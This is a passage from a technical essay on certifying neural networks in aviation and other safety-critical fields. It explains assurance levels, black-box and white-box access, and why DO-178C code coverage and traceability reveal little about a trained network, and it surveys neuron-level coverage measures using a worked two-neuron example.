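# Judging the verification of neural networks that cannot be fully inspected

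## What verification must show, and two ways inspection can be limited

Verification means showing that a product meets its stated requirements. Where a failure can kill people, as in aviation or nuclear power, the organisation seeking approval (the applicant) has to present evidence of this to a regulator or an independent body (the assessor). For software, much of the evidence has come from reading the code. Engineers trace each line to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. A neural network contains little that engineers can read, because its behaviour is determined by numbers that a computer worked out from examples. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, attributes the shortcomings of existing aviation software standards to this change from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

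### How a network comes by its behaviour

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. In a network that works on camera images, the input is the brightness of each pixel, and the output may be a single score between 0 and 1. Layers of small units called neurons connect the input to the output. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and another number called the bias (which engineers often count among the weights), and applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum. A common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. With this function, a neuron with inputs 0.5 and 0.2, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −0.3 has a sum of 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.5, so it passes on 0.5. If the first weight were 0.5 instead of 2, the sum would be −0.25 and the neuron would pass on 0.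 Image networks commonly have millions of weights.

Training sets a network's weights; nobody chooses them. In supervised learning, the method on which aviation guidance has so far concentrated, people collect examples and label each with the right answer, such as whether a picture contains a runway. A training program runs the examples through the network, computes how far the outputs are from the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, describes training in similar terms. Engineers decide how many layers the network has and how long training runs, but they don't write rules for recognizing a runway. They also hold back some labelled examples, the test data, to measure how well the finished network performs.

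*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK nuclear regulator, argues that if anyone could state the correct output for every possible input, an ordinary program could probably do the job. Developers use machine learning when they cannot do this. The written requirement therefore stays at a high level ("identify humans within an image"), and the training data become the real specification. The two can differ without anyone noticing. If every runway in the training pictures is asphalt, for example, the specification omits grass strips even though the requirement covers them.

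Some networks keep learning in service. Adelard mostly sets these aside because the applicant would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. The discussion here also assumes that weights stay fixed after training.

### A runway detector, and the difference between verification and validation

An invented example makes the rest easier to follow. A manufacturer of small aircraft wants to install a forward-facing camera whose network tells the pilot, during an approach to land, whether a runway is in view. The network shall miss the runway in at most 1 of 1,000 approaches. A miss means that the runway lies in the camera's picture at the height where the pilot must decide whether to land, and the network's output is "no runway". The limit applies inside the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system has to work. Six parameters with four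 values each describe it:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | full daylight, low sun, dusk, night |
| Rain | none, light, moderate, heavy |
| Runway surface | asphalt, concrete, gravel, grass |
| Runway lights | off, low, medium, high |
| Crosswind | none, light, moderate, strong |
| Surroundings | fields, town, forest, water |

That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. None includes fog or snow, so evidence for this ODD does not support any claim about landing in fog. The example is realistic, since EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean examined a visual landing guidance system in a joint project that ended in 2020. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) reports on the successor project, which dealt with a network that detects other aircraft.

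NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook defines verification as proof that a product meets each "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection, demonstration or some combination of them. It defines validation as proof that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in the intended environment. A runway detector that reports "runway in view" for every picture, including pictures of open sea, never misses a runway. It meets the 1-in-1,000 limit but is at best useless to the pilot. It would pass verification against that one requirement but fail validation, and the applicant would have to add a second requirement that limits false reports.

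The term "validation data" can mislead. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) explain in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a report for NASA, that machine-learning engineers use it to mean the examples with which they tune a network during development. Good results on these data do not show whether anyone has validated the product.

### Enough for what?

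How much evidence an assessor should demand depends on what happens when the product fails. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for large aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes and requires the more severe ones to be rarer. Aviation standards assign each class an assurance level, from A for the most severe to E for the least.

| Level | Worst failure | Effect, in brief | How often it may happen |
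|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Not expected in the whole life of all aeroplanes of the type |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | A few times in the life of all aeroplanes of the type |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload | Several times across a number of aeroplanes of the type |
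| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | May happen in the life of each aeroplane |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No safety limit |

An assurance level sets the rigour of the planned actions by which the applicant shows that it has found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. For conventional software at level A, these actions include MC/DC, a demanding measure of code coverage. Completing them does not measure how often the software fails, so the letters are not failure rates.

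Suppose the runway detector only lights a lamp for a pilot who is also looking out of the window. A miss then causes a moment of doubt and perhaps an unnecessary second approach, so the failure is probably minor. If the same network, with the same weights, guides an automatic landing, a false report of a runway could put the aeroplane into a field, and the failure is catastrophic. The test results are identical in both cases, but results that are good enough for the lamp fall far short of what automatic landing needs. If the network only just meets the miss limit, a fleet that flies 500 approaches a day will have a miss every two days on average. Pilots could tolerate that rate from a lamp, but no regulator could accept it for an event that should never occur in the life of the fleet.

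The principle is older than neural networks. NASA warns engineers who reuse a product not to rely on its "pedigree" from the original application, and requires them to verify and validate it again for the new one. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also considers the degree of reliance, and says that a software tool may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. There is not yet a standard table that converts an assurance level into an amount of evidence for a neural network. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence that an applicant needs but expressly leave open how much of each is sufficient for a given criticality.

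### Withheld weights and unreadable weights

People call a neural network a "black box" for two different reasons, and the remedies differ.

One reason is that the assessor lacks access to the weights, the data or the training records. Suppose the aircraft manufacturer buys its runway network from a supplier that delivers a sealed unit and regards everything inside as a trade secret. The assessor can only feed in pictures and record the outputs. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, report that recent audits of the most advanced AI systems relied mainly on this kind of access, called black-box access. They contrast it with white-box access, to the weights and the intermediate values that the network computes, and with "outside-the-box" access, to such things as training methods, data, documentation and the developer's own test findings.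 *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit. The two claims are compatible, because an assessor must be able to run the system to get direct evidence about it, but still lacks a good deal of information if that is all they can do.

The other reason is limited legibility. The assessor has the weights but cannot tell from reading them what the network will do. Suppose the manufacturer trained the runway network itself and hands over everything: the training pictures, the training program and a file of five million weights. One of those weights is −0.0173. It does not stand for rain, dusk or anything else an engineer could name. The assessor can run any picture through the network and get exactly the output that the aircraft would get, but cannot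 learn from reading the file how the network will behave on all the pictures nobody has run.

The difficulty Adelard describes affects developers as much as outsiders. A trained model is so complex that independent checks often amount to testing it "as a 'black box'", however much of it can be inspected. Its output also tends to vary irregularly with the input, so correct answers on two similar pictures are weak evidence about a picture in between. For all but the simplest models, nobody can predict what a change to the weights will do. An engineer who retrains the runway network to fix its misses at dusk may change its behaviour in full daylight, so they have to repeat all the tests.

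So handing over the weights solves the problem of limited access but not the problem of limited legibility. A conventional program in a sealed unit has only the access problem, since a competent reader could start work as soon as the supplier released the source code. Disclosing the network's weights is still useful. Casper and colleagues point out that access to the inner workings lets an auditor mount stronger attacks, which here means computing which small changes to a picture are most likely to produce a wrong answer instead of guessing. This improves the search for failures, but an auditor who finds none still hasn't read the network and confirmed that there are none.

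The distinction matters because a contract can give an assessor access to a network but cannot make the network legible. Access does not require publication. EASA defines auditability as a system's ability to undergo assessment of its learning algorithms, data and design processes, and notes that this need not make intellectual property openly available. An assessor who meets a "black box" should first find out which kind it is. If the supplier is withholding something, the assessor can ask for it. If nobody can interpret the weights, more paperwork from the supplier will not help, and the evidence has to come from something other than reading the weights.

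### The assessor's four questions

Whatever the evidence is, it has to answer these:

1. Does the model do what its requirements state?
2. Does it do anything that nobody asked for?
3. Will this hold on unseen inputs?
4. Is the deployed model the one that the applicant tested?

Agogino and colleagues treat two requirements as central to fitness for purpose. A learned component must contribute correctly to the aircraft's functions, and it must not cause or contribute to a failure that results in harm.

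To show that a network meets its requirements, developers usually score it by its average error over a set of pictures, but Agogino and colleagues caution that such scores do not readily relate to safety objectives. The runway requirement concerns approaches, and one approach yields hundreds of pictures. An error in 1 picture of 1,000 could mean scattered single bad frames, which the pilot would never notice, or a long run of bad frames on the same few approaches at dusk. The applicant has to explain how picture scores translate into missed approaches before the error rate can be used to judge whether the network meets the requirement.

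Behaviour that nobody asked for is harder to look for because there is no list of it. EASA calls this "unintended behaviour", meaning operation contrary to the intended functionality. For example, the runway network might respond to a straight canal, or a lit motorway at night, as it does to a runway. In a conventional program, some lines of code would have to produce such behaviour, and a reviewer might notice that they serve no requirement, but in the network the same weights produce both the right answers and the wrong ones.

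Then there is the step from the pictures that the applicant has to the pictures that the aircraft will meet. Generalisation means performing as well on unseen inputs from the ODD as on the data used in development. Agogino and colleagues measure the shortfall as a generalisation gap:

generalisation gap = error over all inputs in use − error on the training data

Nobody can know the error over all inputs in use, so developers estimate it from test data. If the network misses the runway in 1 of 5,000 training approaches and in 3 of 1,000 test approaches, the estimated gap is 0.3% − 0.02% = 0.28 percentage points, and the network fails its requirement despite its low training error. This estimate is valid only if the test data are independent of the training data and come from the same distribution. If a developer films one approach and puts alternate frames into the two sets, the sets are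 not independent, and the gap will be small but uninformative. Robustness is a related requirement that the network keep its intended behaviour when the input varies within stated bounds, for instance because of dirt on the lens.

Most people would not think of the last question when they picture software testing. A newly trained network runs on the developer's computers, and engineers must convert it to fit it into an aircraft. They may remove neurons that contribute little, store the weights with fewer digits, and run the result on different hardware. EASA therefore distinguishes the trained model from the "inference model" adapted to the target platform. Small numerical differences between the two can matter. If the runway lamp lights at a score of 0.5, and conversion lowers the score for some picture from 0.502 to 0.498, the network misses a runway it had correctly detected before. Cima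 and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the network moves from the development environment to the operational one. Agogino and colleagues would have the applicant measure the converted model again on the test data and confirm that it still generalises and is still robust. An assessor should therefore check which version of the network produced the test results.

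## Why code coverage and traceability say little about a network

For ordinary avionics software, applicants can answer the assessor's questions by following DO-178C, a standard that the US organisation RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued in 2011. US and European regulators recognize it. An applicant could put the program that runs a neural network through the same process and get a perfect coverage report, but the report would contain almost no information about whether the network can recognize a runway.

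### How DO-178C checks ordinary software

Engineers first write high-level requirements for the software, then break these down into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Programmers write the code and record which requirement each part implements. Engineers can follow these trace links in both directions to find requirements that have not been implemented and code that does not implement any requirement.

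Testers then write tests from the requirements, for normal and abnormal inputs, and check that every requirement has a test. They measure structural coverage, the share of the program's structure that those tests have exercised, only after that. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) explain why the order matters in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. Someone who writes tests from the code tends to take its actual output for the right answer, and cannot notice a requirement that the programmer forgot. Coverage therefore serves as a check on tests already written from the requirements. A line of code counts as exercised only if the test that ran it also compared the result with the requirement behind that line.

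The committee that drafted the previous edition, DO-178B, included coverage to guard against unintended functions. Tests written from requirements may never run code that no requirement mentions, and that code could still run in flight. If the tests show that every intended function works, and coverage shows that those tests ran all the code, the software is unlikely to contain a function that nobody intended.

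The required structural coverage depends on the assurance level. Level D requires none. At level C, tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and level A adds MC/DC.

### MC/DC on a single decision

Suppose the conventional code around the runway detector lights the lamp if A and (B or C), where A means that the camera is working, B that the network's score is at least 0.5, and C that the pilot is pressing the lamp's test button. A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests do this:

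| Test | A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | on |
| 2 | false | true | false | off |
| 3 | true | false | false | off |
| 4 | true | false | true | on |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the lamp switches between on and off. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, because the lamp is on once and off once. But they would give the same results even if the programmer had left out everything after A.

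A decision with n separate conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With 36 conditions, the minimum for MC/DC is generally 37 tests, while trying every combination takes about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at 100 tests a second. Decisions this large are rare, but they do occur. Hayhurst and colleagues report a survey of about 20,000 logical expressions in the level A software of five airborne units, in which two expressions had 36 or more conditions.

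Suppose the testers wrote only tests 1, 2 and 3. The coverage report shows that no test has demonstrated an effect of C, and the engineers have to find out why. If the requirements mention the test button, a test is missing. If the button is a wanted feature that nobody wrote down, a requirement is missing. If it is left over from a laboratory prototype, the engineers should remove the code. They can keep code that they have deliberately switched off for this aircraft, but they have to show that it cannot run by accident. Coverage is useful because a gap leads engineers to one of these discoveries.

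### A network of two neurons

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, two neurons and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

Programmers do not normally write separate code for each neuron. They write one loop that serves all of them and reads the weights from a file. The program that runs a trained network in this way is the inference program:

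```
for each neuron i:
    s = w[i][1]*x1 + w[i][2]*x2 + b[i]
    if s > 0:  h[i] = s
    else:      h[i] = 0
y = v[1]*h[1] + v[2]*h[2]
```

Here the file contains weights (1, −1) and bias 0 for neuron 1, weights (1, 1) and bias −1 for neuron 2, and output weights v = (1, −1).

A single test with the input (0.6, 0.2) achieves the full coverage that DO-178C requires for software whose failure could destroy an aeroplane. For neuron 1, the sum s is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the condition "s > 0" is true and h1 = 0.4. For neuron 2, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.2, so the condition is false and h2 = 0. The output is 0.4. Every line has run, the branch has gone both ways, and the loop has both repeated and ended. Each decision has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing further.

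If we change the output weights from (1, −1) to (1, 1), so that y = h1 + h2, the same lines and branches run and the coverage report still shows 100%. The test still passes too, because h2 is 0 for this input and the output remains 0.4. But for the input (0.9, 0.7), the right output is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, and the altered network gives 0.8. If the lamp lights whenever y is positive, it now lights when it should stay dark. Output weights of (−7, 100) would make the original test fail, with −2.8 instead of 0.4, but the coverage report would be the same. People can find wrong weights only by comparing outputs with known right answers, and the comparison covers only the inputs they tried.

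Full-sized networks have the same problem. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write that a single test case can yield 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. They draw on experience at two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics supplier.

The number of tests needed for full coverage also depends on how the programmer writes the calculation, even though every version of the network computes the same function. If the code uses a single processor instruction to find the larger of two numbers, the neurons contain no branch and any one input is enough. If each neuron has its own "if" statement, the testers need two inputs, such as (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.9), so that each neuron is on for one and off for the other.

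Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) argue in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* that one test satisfies MC/DC when the activation function is smooth, such as the arctangent, but that MC/DC is almost intractable with the activation function used here, because the branching possibilities grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The second claim seems too strong, because MC/DC requires every branch to go both ways but doesn't require every combination of branches, and only the number of combinations grows exponentially. Covering the combinations would be more informative, since the output is a simple linear formula for any fixed pattern of neurons on and off. But while two neurons have four patterns, 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰. Researchers have looked for feasible measures in between, such as neuron coverage, which counts the neurons that tests drive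 above a threshold.

### The argument in steps

The case against code coverage as evidence about a network is short:

1. Structural coverage records which parts of a program's control flow (its statements and branches) the tests have exercised.
2. An unexercised part reveals an untested behaviour only if different behaviours take different routes through the code.
3. In a network, practically all behaviours take the same route, and the weights determine which behaviour results.
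4. So full coverage of the inference program is no evidence that the tests have exercised the network's behaviours, and no gap will draw attention to a behaviour that nobody asked for.

Cheng and colleagues' experiment supports the third step. They trained networks of different sizes on the same data to suggest manoeuvres for a car on a motorway, then computed the highest leftward speed each network could suggest while another vehicle was on the car's left. This maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second across the five networks for which the computation found one. One inference program could run all five and produce the same coverage report for each, despite this difference in safety.

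One objection to the second step is that conventional programs also contain numbers, and coverage doesn't catch errors in them. If a flight-control program multiplies a signal by 0.52 when it should multiply by 0.25, coverage can be complete even though the program is wrong. Other checks catch such errors. The number 0.25 appears in a requirement, so a reviewer can compare it with the code, and one or two tests are enough to check a simple multiplication. Networks are different because nearly all of their behaviour depends on such numbers, and no requirement specifies what they should be.

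Tracking data instead of branches does not help either. Hayhurst and colleagues mention criteria that follow a value from where a program assigns it to where the program uses it, although DO-178B has no explicit objective of this kind. In the two-neuron network, the input (0.6, 0.2) makes the program read every weight and use every intermediate result, so the wrong output weights would pass this check too.

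### No requirement corresponds to a weight

Trace links, like coverage, give a reviewer little evidence about a network. AVSI's *Final Report AFE 87* (2020), from a research consortium project that included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA, states that existing assurance processes need explicitly specified behaviour and traceability down to the source code. It cites the lack of such a specification as one reason machine learning needs new approaches.

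The runway detector is required to work at dusk, but no specific set of its weights implements that requirement. All five million weights enter the calculation for every picture, so an accurate trace table would link every weight to every requirement. Engineers use trace tables to find requirements and code that have no links, but this table would contain neither, whatever the network had learned.

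Cheng and colleagues suggest linking neurons instead of weights, by finding the input features that activate each one. They report that available techniques achieved this only partially. Another option is to move the trace links to the training data. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel did this in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*. They built a network that finds airport signs in camera images, and treated its training pictures as part of the high-level requirements. Reviewers checked the pictures for accuracy and for compliance with the written requirements. Testers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements they covered.

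This worked for the least critical version of the product, which only reads signs aloud to the pilot. The network exceeded 99% average precision on its test images against a requirement of 95%, although only about 50 of those images came from real airports and the rest from a flight simulator. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that such a system can meet all the necessary objectives for level D. This is less surprising than it sounds, because level D doesn't require examining the inside of the software. It has no structural coverage objective, and the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) records that DO-178C also dropped the level D objectives for developing low-level requirements and source code. Dmitriev and colleagues name structural coverage and low-level requirements as the obstacles from level C upwards.

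*Runway Sign Classifier*, the next study by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, covered a level C version that could brake the aircraft. It avoided the earlier obstacles instead of removing them. The system ran two networks with different designs, trained on pictures from different flight simulators, and suppressed the output when they disagreed. The team argued that, with this arrangement, each network needs to meet only level D. They also tagged each data file with the conditions named in the requirements, such as snow or dusk, and made a table showing which conditions had pictures. The table is useful because an empty row exposes missing data, but having pictures of signs in snow doesn't show that the network learned to read them.

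### Could the weights count as parameter data?

Unlike DO-178B, DO-178C has rules for parameter data items. Engineers keep these data in a file separate from the program, and the data change the program's behaviour without changing its code. A typical example is a table of speed limits for a particular type of aircraft. A weight file also fits this description, so an applicant might propose to verify the weights as parameter data and apply the usual rules to the code.

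In a topic paper on the two objectives for parameter data, the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, explains what this would involve. The paper is explanatory and is not official policy. The file must have the structure defined in the high-level requirements, with no extra elements. Each element must have the correct value, be consistent with the others, and comply with its stated attributes, such as its permitted range. At levels A to C, verification must also cover every element. The Forum compares this last objective to structural coverage for code and suggests that applicants could meet it by tracing each element to the tests that verify it.

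Some of this is easy for a network. A script can confirm that the file holds exactly five million numbers in the right arrangement, each within its permitted range. Coverage of the elements is also easy, because processing one picture uses every weight, and every weight therefore traces to every test.

An engineer can look up a speed limit in the aircraft's specification, but there is nowhere to look up whether a weight should be −0.0173. In the two-neuron network, doubling the weights of neuron 1 from (1, −1) to (2, −2) doubles h1. Halving the neuron's output weight from 1 to 0.5 cancels this change, so y stays the same for every possible input. Since both sets of weights produce identical behaviour, no requirement about behaviour, however detailed, can determine whether the first weight should be 1 or 2.

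An applicant could answer that the high-level requirements have to specify values only "when applicable", as the FAA summarizes the standard. The requirements then need not list five million numbers, but each element must still have a correct value. The applicant could define the correct value as the one that training produced, and compare the two files. This comparison usefully shows that nobody has corrupted or swapped the file, but a badly trained network also passes it. Or the applicant could call the weights jointly correct if the network passes its tests. This is reasonable, but all the evidence then comes from the tests and none from the rules on parameter data.

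Classifying the weights as parameter data may even make approval harder. The objective about correct values also applies at level D, but it is not among the level D objectives that Dmitriev and colleagues analysed. An applicant who classified the weights this way would have to address whether their values are correct even at level D, a question that Dmitriev and colleagues avoided with their sign reader.

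### What verifying the code still establishes

DO-178C is still useful for a product that contains a network, because the inference program is ordinary software and can contain ordinary mistakes, such as a loop that skips the last neuron or a missing response to a blank camera frame. A coverage gap in this program means a missing test, a missing requirement or unneeded code. An assessor should accept the coverage report as evidence about the program, but not about what the network has learned.

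Code-level verification can also settle whether a network meets its timing requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues, for instance, required theirs to process an image within 100 milliseconds. Most image networks perform the same number of operations for every image, which makes coverage uninformative but means the worst-case execution time is easier to establish than for a program with many branches. The hardware can remove this advantage, as EASA warns that graphics processors may behave in ways that existing guidance does not cover, such as complex interference between tasks.

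Code-level work also has to answer the question of whether the deployed model is the one that the applicant tested. EASA's 2024 concept paper sets out objectives for this, which apply to the step from the trained model to the version on the aircraft:

| Objective | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| IMP-04 | Identify every conversion and optimisation after training, and the tools it needs, and validate its effect on behaviour and performance |
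| IMP-05 | Develop the inference software and hardware under suitable assurance processes (for software, normally those for conventional code) |
| IMP-06 | Verify that no transformation has adversely altered the model's defined properties |
| IMP-07 | Assess the differences between the training computers and the platform used to verify the deployed model, for example in their mathematical libraries |
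| IMP-08 | Measure the deployed model's performance on the test data |
| IMP-09 | Verify that the output remains stable under disturbances such as sensor noise |
| IMP-10 | Verify robustness in adverse conditions, including inputs from outside the ODD |

These are anticipated expectations and are not binding. EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the paper for comment until 12 August, and still described it as "proposed" in its paper for a September conference.

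EASA sorts changes to the model by whether they affect its behaviour. Removing parts needed only for training should not affect it, and neither should a faster method of doing the same multiplications, apart from rounding. Pruning (removing neurons or weights) and quantisation (storing the weights with fewer digits) may affect it, in which case the change belongs to the training stage. The applicant then has to assess the effect of the change and include it in the verification of the trained model. An applicant who prunes the network after the final tests therefore has to repeat them.

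The two-neuron network shows why a good score on the test data isn't enough. Suppose a developer removes neuron 2, so that y = h1. Whenever x1 + x2 is at most 1, neuron 2 would have output 0, so the pruned network gives the same result. If 990 of 1,000 test inputs meet this condition, the error rate can rise by at most one percentage point. But for (0.9, 0.7) the output changes from −0.4 to 0.2, and the lamp lights when it should not. If inputs like this are rare in the test data but common on approaches to one airport, the average error rate hides a serious change in how the network behaves there.

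It is safer to also compare the two models output by output. EASA expects the applicant to state in advance how far the outputs may differ. Suppose the tolerance for the runway detector is 0.01 and the lamp lights at a score of 0.5. If every output stays within the tolerance, conversion can change whether the lamp lights only for pictures that the trained model scored between 0.49 and 0.51. If 3 of 10,000 test pictures fall into this band, conversion can have changed at most 3 decisions in the test set. For pictures outside the test set, the applicant needs an argument that the tolerance always holds. EASA expects that applicants will need specific verification methods to show that conversion has preserved the model's properties, and gives formal methods (mathematical proof) as an example. Such proofs must account for rounding by the aircraft's processor.

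Checking the program and the processor separately is not enough either. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, who describe the draft industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, the applicant can assess the fidelity of the implemented model only after integrating it into the overall system or software. Suppose the network was trained on pictures that store each pixel's colours in the order red, green, blue, but the aircraft's camera supplies them in the order blue, green, red. The camera meets its specification, and the inference program reproduces the trained model exactly on the stored test pictures. In the aircraft, however, the network receives pictures with red and blue swapped, unlike those it was trained on. Only a test with the real camera connected would reveal the error.

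## Coverage measures designed for neurons

Code coverage fails on a neural network because nearly all of the network's behaviours run the same code. In 2017 researchers began to look for a replacement that counts neurons instead of lines and branches, and they have since proposed many such measures. Other researchers have tested whether a high score is meaningful, with mostly discouraging results.

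### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed the original measure, neuron coverage. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold that the tester chooses, for example 0. Then:

neuron coverage = neurons that at least one test activates ÷ all neurons

(The formula printed in their paper requires every test to activate the neuron, but their text and later papers use the definition given here.)

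The measure looked more demanding than code coverage. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tried, one random input ran 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They also built a tool that alters an input to make several networks trained for the same task disagree, and to activate neurons that earlier inputs had not. It found, for example, a steering network that correctly turned left on one picture of a road but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. This was a useful discovery, but the disagreement between networks exposed the error, and coverage only helped guide the search.

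On the two-neuron network, the single input (0.8, 0.5) gives full neuron coverage. Neuron 1 outputs 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and neuron 2 outputs 0.8 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.3, so both exceed a threshold of 0. (The output y is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, which does not exceed the threshold, but some later definitions count only the neurons between input and output.) This calculation does not use the output weights, so neuron coverage is still 100% with the wrong weights (1, 1).

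Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of 5,000 texts on Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Average coverage was 97% with a threshold of 0.25, 60% with 0.5 and 37% with 0.75. An applicant who may choose the threshold after running the tests can therefore report higher coverage by picking a lower threshold.

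### Finer measures of the same kind

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, replaced the single threshold with the range of outputs that each neuron produces on the training data. They defined five measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | Sections that at least one test reaches, after cutting each neuron's training range into k equal sections | k × number of neurons |
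| Neuron boundary coverage | Range limits, upper and lower, that at least one test passes | 2 × number of neurons |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | Neurons that at least one test drives above their upper limit | Number of neurons |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test | Number of neurons |
| Top-k neuron patterns | Different combinations of most active neurons, taken across all layers | Nothing (it is a plain count) |

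Suppose neuron 1 of the small network produced outputs between 0 and 0.8 in training, and k is 4. The input (0.8, 0.5) gives 0.3, in the second section, and (0.9, 0.2) gives 0.7, in the fourth. These two tests cover half of the neuron's sections. The input (1, 0.1) gives 0.9, which is above the upper limit. No input can give an output below the lower limit, because this activation function never outputs less than 0. If the same is true of every neuron in a network, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%, however good the tests are.

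Ma and colleagues tried the measures on networks that recognize handwritten digits or everyday objects. They added adversarial images to the test set, which are images an attacker has altered slightly so that the network gets them wrong. In one digit network this raised boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2%, and they took such increases to suggest that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the enlarged test set had 20,000 images instead of 10,000, and none of these measures can fall when tests are added. To show that the errors caused the increase, one has to compare it with the increase from adding the same number of harmless images.

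### Patterns, and the opposite failure

Neuron coverage is too easy to complete because it looks at neurons one at a time. The obvious remedy is to look at which neurons are on together. The two-neuron network has four on/off patterns, and four inputs cover them:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.5) | on | on |
| (0.6, 0.2) | on | off |
| (0.7, 0.9) | off | on |
| (0.2, 0.5) | off | off |

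With 300 neurons and up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) patterns, no test set can do this. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10²⁶. Some patterns may be impossible. If the 300 neurons form one layer with only two inputs, at most 45,151 patterns can occur, because 300 lines cut a plane into no more regions than that. But a network that takes camera images has far more than 300 inputs, so this argument no longer rules out any patterns.

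Top-k patterns have a similar problem. Ma and colleagues ran 5,000 photographs through two large image networks and counted 4,999 patterns in each, even when they recorded only the most active neuron in each layer. Nearly every photograph produced its own pattern, so the measure did little more than count the photographs.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, looked for something between these extremes and took MC/DC as their model. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A test set covers a pair of neurons, one from each layer, if it contains two inputs between which both neurons change in a specified way. There are four versions:

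| Criterion | Change in the earlier neuron | Change in the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Switches on or off, while the rest of its layer does not switch | Switches |
| Value-sign (VS) | Changes its value by a significant amount, while no neuron in its layer switches | Switches |
| Sign-value (SV) | Switches, while the rest of its layer does not | Changes its value by a significant amount without switching |
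| Value-value (VV) | Changes its value by a significant amount, while no neuron in its layer switches | Changes its value by a significant amount without switching |

The tester defines what is significant, for instance a doubling. The coverage figure is the share of all such pairs that the tests cover. (The definitions also allow groups of neurons in place of single ones.)

In the two-neuron network, we can treat the sign of the output y as the decision. Changing the input from (0.9, 0.3) to (0.7, 0.9) switches neuron 1 off, leaves neuron 2 on, and changes y from 0.4 to −0.6, so these two inputs give sign-sign coverage of neuron 1 and the output. The inputs (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.7) do the same for neuron 2 and the output. With the wrong output weights (1, 1), y can never be negative, so no tests could give sign-sign coverage of either neuron and the output. The wrong weights therefore change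 sign-sign coverage, but not code coverage or neuron coverage.

Engineers struggle to decide what to do about a gap in neuron coverage because they cannot trace it as they would a gap in ordinary code. If no test makes neuron 41 switch neuron 97, a test may be missing, or neuron 41 may never have that effect in the trained network. No requirement mentions either neuron, so nobody can tell whether the gap is a defect.

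The criteria are feasible for small networks. Three layers of 100 neurons have 20,000 pairs of neurons in adjacent layers, far fewer than 2³⁰⁰. On ten small digit networks, Sun and colleagues reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the generated test pairs revealed adversarial examples. However, their search looked for the smallest change to the input that would cover each pair, and adversarial examples are themselves made by small changes that alter the network's answer, so it is hard to know how much of the success is due to the coverage criterion.

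### Does a higher score mean that the tests find more errors?

Ren and colleagues ran the comparison with harmless inputs on language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 slightly altered texts that the model got wrong or 5,000 that it still got right. For example, changing "medicine" to "medicwne" caused an error, but changing "How" to "Htow" did not. If coverage detects errors, the texts that the model got wrong should raise it much more than the others.

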